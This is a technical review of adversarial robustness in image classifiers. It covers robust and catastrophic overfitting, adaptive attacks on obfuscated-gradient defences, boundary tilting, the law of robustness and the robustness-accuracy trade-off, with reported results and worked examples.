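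| Remedy | Lowest attacked test error | Final attacked test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, using held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

No other remedy gave a lower final error than early stopping. Weak versions of the other remedies left most of the overfitting in place, while strong versions kept the network from learning enough.

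Extra images were the only remedy that greatly reduced the lowest test error under attack. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled, which brought the lowest error down to 40.2%. This improvement agrees with the theory of Schmidt and colleagues that robust accuracy needs more data, although the extra images had imperfect labels. The final error averaged 47.1%, but it did not rise steadily to that level. It fluctuated between epochs even after training had converged, so early stopping was still necessary to choose a good epoch.

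Diffusion models, which learn to generate realistic images, can supply still more data. One publicly available robust model used 100 million generated images. Lee and Chung tested whether networks like this make good teachers for adversarial distillation, in which a student network trains on attacked images but learns to match the teacher's probabilities instead of the fixed labels. If overfitting comes from forcing a student to fit images it can't learn robustly, a teacher with low confidence on those images should reduce it.

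The entropy of the teacher's predictions measures its uncertainty. It is 0 for complete certainty and about 2.3 when ten classes are equally likely. On the hard images, the model trained on generated data had an average entropy of 0.059, while another robust model had 1.882. The table gives averages over students trained with five distillation methods.

| Teacher on the hard images | Clean test accuracy | Final attacked test accuracy | Attacked train-test gap | Fall from peak |
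|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 84.3% | 42.5% | 53.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Uncertain | 85.1% | 55.0% | 28.1 points | 0.5 points |

With the uncertain teacher, robust overfitting almost disappeared, and the students were also slightly more accurate on clean images. The two teachers differ in more than their uncertainty, so this comparison alone doesn't establish the cause. But across a wide range of public models, teachers with higher entropy on the hard images tended to produce more robust students. More robust teachers tended to produce less robust students, so generated data may make a network robust without making it a good teacher for a smaller network.

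### When fitting the attacked training data does no harm

An adversarially trained model can reach almost zero loss on attacked training data and still have low error on attacked test data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues call this benign overfitting and give conditions for it in a simplified vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each. All the labels in their data are correct, so benign overfitting here doesn't involve fitting wrong labels.

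Each input again has one patch with a class signal, while the remaining patches contain noise. The important quantities are the number of training examples N, the length of the signal, the attack budget for each patch and the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = length of the signal / (standard deviation of the noise × √d)

where d is the number of coordinates in a patch. Zhang, Ding and colleagues distinguish the cases by the size of the budget:

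- If the budget is below about the length of the signal divided by log d_h, where d_h is the width of the attention layer, overfitting is benign as long as N × SNR² exceeds some constant. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio therefore requires four times as many examples.
- With a larger budget that is still below a constant fraction of the signal, the attack keeps the network from learning where to look. It pays equal attention to every patch and behaves like a linear model. Overfitting can still be benign, but N × SNR² has to be larger and training takes longer.
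- Once the budget reaches the length of the signal, every classifier has an attacked error of at least 25%.

An attacker with a budget of 0.71 times the length of the signals can ensure that no classifier does better than guessing. The signals for the two classes are perpendicular and equally long, so this budget is enough to move both to the point halfway between them.

In simulations with 2 to 22 training examples, the boundary between high and low test accuracy under attack followed the predicted relation between the number of examples and the signal-to-noise ratio. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report the same pattern for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, where they added noise to the images to control the ratio. Nobody knows the ratio for ordinary photographs in advance, so the theory can't predict whether a particular network will overfit harmfully. It does suggest why robust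 overfitting varies so much between datasets.

### Robustness that doesn't reach new classes

Robustness can also deteriorate when the usual learning curves show no sign of a problem. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang et al., 2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", even for classes it was not specifically trained on. In adversarial prompt tuning, developers keep CLIP's weights fixed, replace the fixed words around the class name with a few trainable vectors, and optimise those vectors on attacked images.

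Chen, Zhuang and colleagues tuned prompts on some of the classes in Caltech101, a collection of object photographs. As training continued, loss on attacked test images remained stable for those classes but rose for the classes left out of the tuning. The difference between attacked and clean loss also grew only for the left-out classes. This resembles the dataset-wide overfitting described by Galloway and colleagues, which a test set from the same source cannot detect. It is not robust overfitting as Rice and colleagues define it, since test error on the training classes doesn't rise.

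Chen, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the prompts learn shortcuts that resist attack only on the training classes. In their toy example, one feature separates both the training classes and the new classes in the same direction. A second feature separates the training classes by twice as much but points the other way for the new ones. Adversarial training relies mainly on the second feature because it leaves a wider margin, so the trained model has 0% robust accuracy on the new classes. The example shows that this mechanism is possible, but it guarantees the failure by reversing the second feature, and real classes may not differ so neatly.

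### Resisting one attack and failing against another

Projected gradient descent makes adversarial training slow because every update requires several attack steps. Training with a one-step attack is much faster but can collapse. The network then still resists the one-step attack but fails against an attack with many steps. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, although the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the training data. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) reports a run with a perturbation budget of 16/255 that collapsed in the ninth epoch.

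Because a one-step attack always moves the full distance, training never checks the points in between. Suppose that the loss at a distance δ along the attack direction is

loss = 0.1 + 400·δ·(0.1 − δ)

and the budget is 0.1. The slope at the start is 40, so the attack expects the loss to rise by 4. But at δ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 again, and the network appears to resist. At δ = 0.05 the loss is 1.1, which for a two-class network means a wrong answer, since an even guess has a loss of only 0.69. An attack with smaller steps would find that point.

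Training can make this curvature worse. Lin identifies "abnormal" adversarial examples, which the one-step attack generates but which fail to fool the network. At first there are few, and the decision boundary is only slightly distorted. When the network trains on them, the distortion grows, and the next round of attacks produces more. Lin reports that suppressing these examples prevents the collapse.

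Lin also describes catastrophic overfitting as a shortcut, because the network learns to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust. Small, adaptive changes to the weights during training can disrupt this shortcut. In his view, the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly in all three kinds of overfitting: ordinary, robust and catastrophic. They still need different measurements. Tracking one fixed attack throughout training is enough to reveal robust overfitting, but only a stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting.

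### Testing a defence with attacks adapted to it

A defence can also make an attack fail without being trained to do so. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying an image. Pixels of 0.54 and 0.541 both become 0.5, so the slope of the loss is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The network can still be very vulnerable. Raising the pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 raises its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, which is five times the attacker's change.

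An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step were absent, then test the resulting image on the complete system. Rice and colleagues note that many published defences, including several that preprocess the image, relied on such "obfuscated gradients" and failed against attacks designed to counter them. Methods for detecting adversarial examples failed in a similar way.

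Low error under a standard attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker has tried to get around the specific defence. This means including every part of the system in the attack, replacing steps whose gradients are useless, and also trying attacks that don't use gradients. A defence with zero gradients can still work, however. The thresholding step in Schmidt and colleagues' second model has a zero gradient almost everywhere, but it provably undoes every permitted change.

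Even among adversarially trained networks, the size of a measured improvement depends on the attack used. Against projected gradient descent with 20 steps, student networks taught by Lee and Chung's uncertain teacher were 12.5 points more accurate than those taught by the nearly certain one. Against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, the difference was 9.9 points (50.6% versus 40.7%).

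Certification methods prove that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer, so they give an upper bound on the true attacked error that doesn't depend on any particular attack. Exact certification is generally too slow for large networks. Faster methods give looser guarantees, so they can fail to certify an image that no attacker could exploit.

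## Model size and regularisation

The standard ways to reduce overfitting are to use a smaller model or to penalise complexity, which is known as regularisation. Both usually narrow the gap between clean training error and clean test error, because they make it harder for a model to fit accidental patterns in its training sample. If those patterns also cause adversarial vulnerability, both methods should make a model harder to attack, as they do for linear classifiers trained on raw pixels.

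### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that an overfitted linear classifier is vulnerable because its decision boundary tilts until it lies very close to the data.

Suppose each input has two coordinates. Positive examples cluster around (1, 0) and negative ones around (−1, 0). Within each class, x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.2 and x₂ of only 0.01. The natural boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, at a distance of 1 from each class centre. Now add one odd training example at (0.1, −0.015) with a negative label. The vertical boundary gets it wrong, but this rule gets it right, since 0.1 − 0.15 is negative:

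answer = sign(x₁ + 10x₂)

The new rule still classifies nearly every ordinary input correctly, because 10x₂ is usually around 0.1 while x₁ is close to 1 or −1. However, its boundary is almost horizontal and passes within 1/√(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.1 of each class centre. An attacker can reach the boundary from (1, 0) by lowering x₂ by 0.1. Ordinary inputs never have such values of x₂, so clean test error doesn't reveal the problem.

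Images have many directions in which the data barely vary, so a linear classifier can fit many odd examples this way. Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the angle δ between the classifier's weights and the line that joins the two class centres. If the boundary passes midway between the centres,

distance from a class centre to the boundary = cos δ × half the distance between the centres

Tilting the decision boundary reduces accuracy only slightly. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the answers but reduces the boundary's distance from the data to about a sixth.

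To show that fitting noise produces this tilt, Tanay and Griffin generated images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black or all white, depending on the class. A support vector machine (SVM) trained on these images learned to use only the right half. To change its answer, an attacker had to turn that half past mid-grey towards the other class's colour, which a person would also see as a change of class. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept the labels. With regularisation, the SVM had a training error of 2.2% and a tilt of about 3°. Without it, the training error was 0% and the tilt was 87°, and barely visible changes fooled the classifier.

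They found the same relationship on MNIST 3s and 7s. Weakening the regularisation in seven steps increased the tilt from 4° to 83°. At the three weakest settings, training error approached zero while test error rose, so these classifiers were overfitted in the sense of having a train-test gap. They also put more weight on directions in which the images barely vary.

But the tilt grew almost steadily across all seven settings, while test error was lowest at the middle one. About half of the tilt therefore developed while accuracy on new images was improving, so overfitting can't explain that half. Removing the tilt also doesn't remove all vulnerability, since Szegedy and colleagues could still fool a heavily regularised linear classifier.

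Tanay and Griffin also question whether linear classifiers are vulnerable because images have many pixels. When they enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to fool an SVM on 99% of test images rose from 4.6 to 31, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. But enlarging an image adds pixels without adding much independent evidence, so this result doesn't rule out that more inputs increase vulnerability in tasks where each input adds weak evidence of its own.

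### Why deep networks are different

Weight decay limits tilting only if the size of a weight reflects how far an attacker has to move the pixels. In the two-coordinate example, the tilted rule has weights of 1 and 10, so the penalty on its squared weights is 1 + 100 = 101. If a developer first divides x₂ by its standard deviation of 0.01, a common way to prepare data, the same rule needs a weight of only 0.1 on the rescaled coordinate. The penalty falls to 1.01 and no longer discourages the tilt, even though the boundary hasn't moved.

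Tanay and Griffin found that regularised classifiers trained on MNIST could be accurate on new digits without being robust. When they rescaled each pixel, the SVM with the best-performing penalty had a test error of 1.2% and a tilt of about 86°, a larger tilt than any SVM trained on raw pixels had. When they rescaled every principal direction of the data, the test error was 1.5% and the tilt was almost exactly 90°, and a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool the classifier.

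A deep network transforms its input many times, and a penalty on its later weights doesn't directly measure distance in pixels. Tanay and Griffin nevertheless hypothesise that overfitting makes deep networks vulnerable through a nonlinear version of tilting. Their evidence is that adversarial changes look like meaningless noise for both deep networks and overfitted linear classifiers. This is weak evidence because Ilyas and colleagues found that such changes can contain patterns that help a new network classify clean images.

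In *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, Tanay concedes that the simple picture doesn't apply to modern deep networks, whose boundaries are too convoluted to show in a single plane. He still regards adversarial examples as a symptom of overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt in deep networks' boundaries, which would mean it regularises these networks in a way that weight decay does not.

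### Weight decay compared with adversarial training

For logistic regression, adversarial training looks much like weight decay. Let m be the score in favour of the correct label, which an ℓ∞ attack can lower by ε‖w‖₁, or ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The two methods then minimise the averages of

adversarial training: log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

ℓ1 weight decay: log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁

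where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training applies the penalty inside the loss, while weight decay adds it outside. The table shows the effect for ‖w‖₁ = 4 and ε = λ = 0.25.

| Score for the correct label, m | Ordinary loss | Added by adversarial training | Added by weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 1 |

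Adversarial training almost stops penalising a model's weights once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even if no attack within the budget could succeed. In a model that underfits, the penalty from adversarial training persists and makes the underfitting worse.

Weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more when a model has several classes or layers, because it counts the worst change for each output or hidden unit separately, while an attacker has to choose a single change that affects all of them. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the network with over 5% training error. Weaker penalties let the network train but had no regularisation benefit.

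They also report that dropout does not significantly reduce vulnerability. Dropout makes a network less dependent on any one unit, but a small change to the input can alter many units at once.

Weight decay may still help some networks. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) found that stronger weight decay raised certified accuracy, the share of inputs proven safe from attack. Tighter proofs may account for part of the improvement.

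The other classical cure, a smaller model, had opposite effects in ordinary and adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the clean test error of MNIST networks of two sizes:

| Units per layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.94% | 0.84% |
| 1,600 | 1.14% | 0.78% |

The larger network overfitted slightly under ordinary training but did best under adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed its stopping rule for adversarial training, so size may not account for the whole improvement.

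### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a small model can't fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in a model's output per unit of distance between inputs. If a model gives an input a score of 1, meaning "positive", and its answer changes at 0, an attacker has to move the input by at least 1/L to change the answer.

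Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and p the number of parameters. The noise level σ² is the average squared error that even the best possible predictor would make on new data. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem is:

if average training loss ≤ σ² − γ, then L ≥ (γ/σ) · √(nd/p)

The law concerns overfitting in the sense that a training loss below the noise level means the model has fitted some of the noise. About n parameters are enough to fit n points, but L is then at least of order √d, and √d is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Keeping L at a constant size takes on the order of nd parameters.

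The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, so σ² is above zero.
- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant on most of them. More exactly, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

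The proof bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a smooth function can't output +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share. One of the two shares is at most about e^(−d/L²), so the function fits all n labels with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For any of them to be likely to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

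The law does not hold in general without a limit on the size of the parameters. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that violates it by storing an enormous amount of information in one huge parameter. They left open the case of two-layer networks with unlimited weights, which *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the theorem to models with several outputs and to training examples that depend on one another.

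### An estimate for MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the adversarially trained MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, and call the comparison highly speculative. They use an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because the digit images vary in far fewer independent ways than their 784 pixels would allow.

| Estimate or observation | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One parameter per training image | 60,000 |
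| Robust test accuracy jumps from about 10% to 90% | About 200,000 |
| nd with an effective dimension of 15 | 900,000 |
| Robust test accuracy reaches about 95% | About 3 million |
| nd with an effective dimension of 150 | 9 million |
| nd with all 784 dimensions | 47 million |

The law's estimate is closer to the observations than an estimate of one parameter per image, but the range is so wide that this is a weak test. The comparison also mixes quantities, because the theorem concerns ℓ2 distance and training loss, while the experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

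Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to ImageNet and suggested that robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robustly trained networks of 2021 had. They assumed an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite an estimate that the dimension is about 40, which would reduce the requirement to around 560 million parameters, a size some of those networks had already reached.

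### What a smooth fit guarantees

The law gives a necessary condition for a smooth fit, and a large model can meet it without being robust or even accurate. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with n(d + 1) parameters that fits any labels. It stores the training points, places a smooth bump as high as the label around each one, and outputs zero elsewhere. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are so far apart that a bump of radius 1 reaches neither the other training points nor a typical new input. The function therefore has a small Lipschitz constant and zero training error, but it outputs zero for typical new inputs, whatever their labels.

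A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that most inputs are vulnerable, since one steep spot is enough to make the constant large. The law also does not apply to a model whose training stops before its loss falls below the noise level.

Bubeck and Sellke left the connection with robust test error as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards solving it. For squared loss and an ℓ2 budget of ε, they show that

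attacked training loss ≤ (√(clean training loss) + Lε)²

Attacked test loss is at least σ², because no model can predict the noise in new labels. The attacked train-test gap is therefore at least σ² minus the upper bound on attacked training loss. With σ² = 0.25, a clean training loss of 0.04, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, attacked training loss is at most 0.09, so the gap is at least 0.16. With L = 5, the bound on attacked training loss is 0.49, which is above σ², so a positive gap is no longer guaranteed.

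A smooth model that has fitted noise must therefore perform worse on attacked test data than on attacked training data. The attack does not cause this gap, since the same formula guarantees a gap of 0.21 on clean data (ε = 0), and the guaranteed gap shrinks as the attack budget ε grows. The result shows that smoothness can protect the training data without making a model robust on new data.

More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on L without assuming isoperimetry. In general, L must be at least of order n^(1/d), the same rate that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) established. This is a very weak requirement in high dimensions: for n = 60,000 and d = 784, n^(1/d) is only 1.01. For models with low attacked loss, they obtain a bound that also depends on the attack budget. The number of parameters does not directly affect either bound and matters only under further assumptions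 such as isoperimetry. More and colleagues report no experiments.

### When more parameters hurt

More parameters can also increase attacked error. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, studied a two-layer network with N hidden units. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and adversarial training adjusts only the N output weights. The true relationship is linear, with added noise:

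y = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d + noise, where ‖β‖₂ = 1

They derive the exact squared error on new attacked inputs as n, d and N grow in proportion. In simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, trained models closely matched the theory. Without an attack, test error showed double descent and was lowest for infinitely large networks. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 1 or 2, larger networks generally had higher error than very small ones. At every network size, a model that always predicts zero would have done better.

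Those budgets are too large for a fair test. Moving an input by 1 in the direction of β changes its true value by 1, which is as much as that value typically varies between inputs. The attack can therefore change the correct answer, and ignoring the input becomes a reasonable strategy. With no noise and smaller budgets of up to 0.5, error under attack was lowest when the network had somewhat more parameters than training examples, and rose as the network grew further.

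This is consistent with the law of robustness because the two results treat the model's fit to the training data differently. Bubeck and Sellke require the model to fit the noise and ask how smooth it can be. Hassani and Javanmard let adversarial training determine the fit and measure error on new data. Peng and Yang note that these adversarially trained models do not interpolate. A small model that leaves some training error may be smoother than a large one that fits all the training data. A model needs many parameters to fit noise smoothly, but a developer who wants robustness may have no reason to fit the noise.

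Hassani and Javanmard also argue that robust interpolation may need fewer than nd parameters. On a sphere of radius 1, attacks much larger than 1/√d defeat every model, so only smaller attacks are useful for comparing models. A Lipschitz constant of order √d is then acceptable, and the law allows this once p is of order n.

Experiments on model size have also produced conflicting results. Bubeck and Sellke cite several studies in which larger networks were much more robust. Hassani and Javanmard cite one in which wider networks had lower clean test error but often gave less stable answers when the input changed.

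The table summarises the evidence for each remedy. Several entries give clean test error or distance to the boundary because the experiments did not directly measure the clean gap or attacked error.

| Remedy | Clean train-test gap | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, linear classifier on raw pixels | Narrows | Falls at small budgets, because the boundary moves away from the data |
| Weight decay, linear classifier on rescaled pixels | Test error is low, at 1.2% to 1.5% | Little protection, because the boundary stays very close to the data |
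| Weight decay, neural networks | No benefit from an ℓ1 penalty in the MNIST test by Goodfellow and colleagues | Certified accuracy rises in small networks |
| Dropout | Usually narrows | No significant reduction, according to Goodfellow and colleagues |
| More parameters, ordinary training | Test error rose from 0.94% to 1.14% on MNIST | A smoother fit becomes possible, but training may not find it |
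| More parameters, adversarial training | Test error fell from 0.84% to 0.78% on MNIST | Falls on MNIST, but can rise in the model of Hassani and Javanmard |

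## Whether robustness costs accuracy

Networks trained to resist attack usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compares training methods on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised robust accuracy from 0.8% to 45.8%.

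If this loss of accuracy is inherent in the task, more data or better training will not remove it. If it comes from limited data, it is another effect of overfitting, in the sense of a gap between training and test error on clean data.

### The argument that the loss is inherent

The argument has three premises:

1. Some features predict the label on clean inputs, but an attacker can reverse them within the budget.
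2. The features that an attacker cannot reverse sometimes point to the wrong label.
3. When the two kinds of feature disagree, a robust model cannot follow the reversible ones, because an attacker could create the same disagreement on other inputs.

In some tasks, a robust model must misclassify some clean inputs that an ordinary model gets right. In an artificial task designed by Tsipras and colleagues, the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time, which limits a robust model to about 95% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary model exceeds 99.9%.

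Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues support the first premise for photographs. The second is more doubtful, because people recognise photographs well using only features they can see. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that if people cannot see a change, a person can classify images accurately and robustly, without trading one for the other. Their argument holds only if the perturbation budget is too small to affect what people see.

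Robustness and accuracy conflict when images of different classes are too close together. Suppose two images with different correct labels are 0.04 apart in the ℓ∞ norm and the attacker's budget ε is 0.03. The image halfway between them is 0.02 from each, so an attacker can turn either one into it. A classifier gives that halfway image a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two originals. This cannot happen if images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart.

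### Distances between classes in real datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four image datasets. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance for each dataset's training set and test set.

| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual budget ε |
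|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, the smallest distance is at least three times the budget, but a conflict requires a distance of at most twice the budget.

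Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every change smaller than r. For two classes, its score is

score(x) = (distance from x to the nearest negative − distance from x to the nearest positive) / 2r

and it answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Suppose the classes are 0.2 apart, so r = 0.1. A positive image is at distance 0 from the positives and at least 0.2 from the negatives, so its score is at least 1. If an attacker moves it by 0.03, each distance changes by at most 0.03, and the score falls by at most 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. The answer stays the same.

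Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task overlap, because normal distributions are unbounded, and that the theorem about this task applies only when the perturbation budget is at least twice the mean of each weak feature.

Their measurements don't fully support this conclusion. They acknowledge that they measured particular images and not the whole distribution. A more basic problem is that ℓ∞ distances between images are large almost automatically. If images were made of 3,072 random numbers between 0 and 1 and labeled by coin toss, the classes would be well separated too. Two random numbers differ by less than 0.2 with a probability of 36%, so the probability that two whole images differ by less than 0.2 everywhere is 0.36^3072, or practically zero. A robust classifier would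 exist for any given set of such images, yet nobody could predict the label of a new one. Separation therefore shows that the usual budgets don't create direct conflicts between known images, but not that robust features are enough to classify new images.

### From existence to learning

The classifier in the proof uses the distance to every possible image of each class, but a learning algorithm has only a sample of these images. A new image can be far from all the training images of the wrong class and even farther from those of its own class.

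*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that robust classifiers can exist even when no learning algorithm can reliably find them. It describes a family of tasks where every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. But every learning algorithm's robust accuracy, averaged over the tasks, is below 51%.

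A small version shows how this can happen. Each input has 30 switches, each set to +1 or −1, and a fixed table, filled in by coin toss, gives a positive or negative label for each combination. The input also includes a number that is 0.1 if the label is positive and −0.1 if it is negative. An ordinary model can use that number to predict the label, but an attacker who can change the input by up to 0.2 can set the number to zero. A robust model has to learn the table, which has 2^30 (about a billion) entries. A million training examples reveal less than 0.1% of them, so the model does no better than chance on nearly all new inputs. Labels of real photographs follow patterns that people can learn, so the example doesn't show that robust image classification is this hard.

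Yang and colleagues also measured where adversarially trained networks lose accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 results are below, with robust accuracy measured by a ten-step attack.

| Training method | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
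| TRADES, strong setting | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points on test images but by only 0.2 points on training images. Almost all of the loss on test images therefore came from a wider gap between clean training and test accuracy, which grew from 6.2 to 16.3 points. However, Sanyal and colleagues found that large perturbation budgets also reduced clean accuracy on the training images.

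A wide gap between training and test accuracy is consistent with limited data, but it could also occur if the loss of accuracy is inherent. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a flexible network could memorise the 5% of training inputs whose robust feature is misleading. It would then have perfect training accuracy and about 95% test accuracy, however much data it had. Changing the amount of data is a better way to distinguish the two explanations.

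### How correct labels can raise error

Limited data can cause a loss of accuracy even when every label is right and a perfect model is available. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with linear regression on three features. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 2), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with value 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, (0, 0, 2).

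Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is off by 0.5. If the features are uncorrelated and the average squares of the first two are 1 and 10, the expected squared error is

- before: 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1
- after: 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75

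The extra example nearly triples the error because two examples can't determine three weights, and the preference for small weights leads to a poor choice among the weights that fit both examples. A third example that determined the remaining weight would reduce the error to zero.

Their second example is closer to adversarial training. The correct value is the input rounded down to a whole number, and nearly all inputs are already whole numbers. Given training inputs from 0 to 4, ordinary training fits the smoothest curve through the points, a straight line, which is also correct at larger whole numbers. Robust training also requires the output to stay constant when the input rises slightly, so the curve must be flat just after each training point. After the last point, the smoothest continuation is to stay flat, so the robust model predicts 4 for an input of 9, when the correct value is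 9.

Any training sample confined to the low numbers would produce this kind of error. It may help explain why Yu and colleagues found that bias rather than variance made up most of the clean error of adversarially trained networks. More data can still remove it. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) notes that, in the same staircase example, the robust curve is more accurate than the straight line once the training inputs cover the whole range.

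On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew. They then used robust self-training to test whether unlabelled images help. In this method, an ordinary network labels the new images and a robust network trains on them together with the original ones, as in Rice and colleagues' test with extra images.

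For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, they prove that this method has no more clean error than ordinary training and that its error under attack equals its clean error. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a 20-step attack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, labelled images only | Clean accuracy, with unlabelled images | Robust accuracy, labelled images only | Robust accuracy, with unlabelled images |
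|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both clean and robust accuracy in both robust methods, so a good part of the original loss in clean accuracy was not inherent. Ordinary training also benefits from the extra images, so the fairest comparison gives it the same data. In that comparison, adversarial training loses 4.6 points instead of the original 7.9, and TRADES loses 6.7 instead of 11.2. The experiment doesn't show whether more data would remove the rest of the loss.

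Models can gain some kinds of robustness without losing accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand small shifts and rotations of up to 30 degrees, robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### When more data widens the gap

More data doesn't always narrow the gap between how well robust and ordinary models generalize. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies a linear classifier whose weights must stay within fixed limits, here −1 and 1. Each feature has mean μ for positive inputs and −μ for negative ones, with standard deviation σ.

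To choose a feature's weight, ordinary training multiplies each training value of the feature by its label and averages the products. It sets the weight to 1 if the average is positive and −1 if it is negative. Adversarial training subtracts ε for each unit of weight, so it sets the weight to zero unless the absolute value of the average is greater than ε.

For one feature with μ = 1 and σ = 2, these rules give the following differences between the two models' average clean scores for the correct label:

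| Training examples | Difference at ε = 0.8 | Difference at ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With very few examples, even the ordinary model often gets the sign of the weight wrong, so robust training can't lower accuracy much. As the sample grows, the ordinary model learns the sign while the robust model still often drops the feature. If ε is below μ, the robust model eventually uses the feature too, because the sample average settles above ε. If ε is above μ, the robust model eventually drops the feature permanently.

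Chen, Min and colleagues prove that both patterns hold in general, and that the sample size up to which the gap keeps growing can become arbitrarily large as ε approaches μ from below. The same model therefore has both a statistical loss that enough data removes and an inherent loss that becomes clearer with more data.

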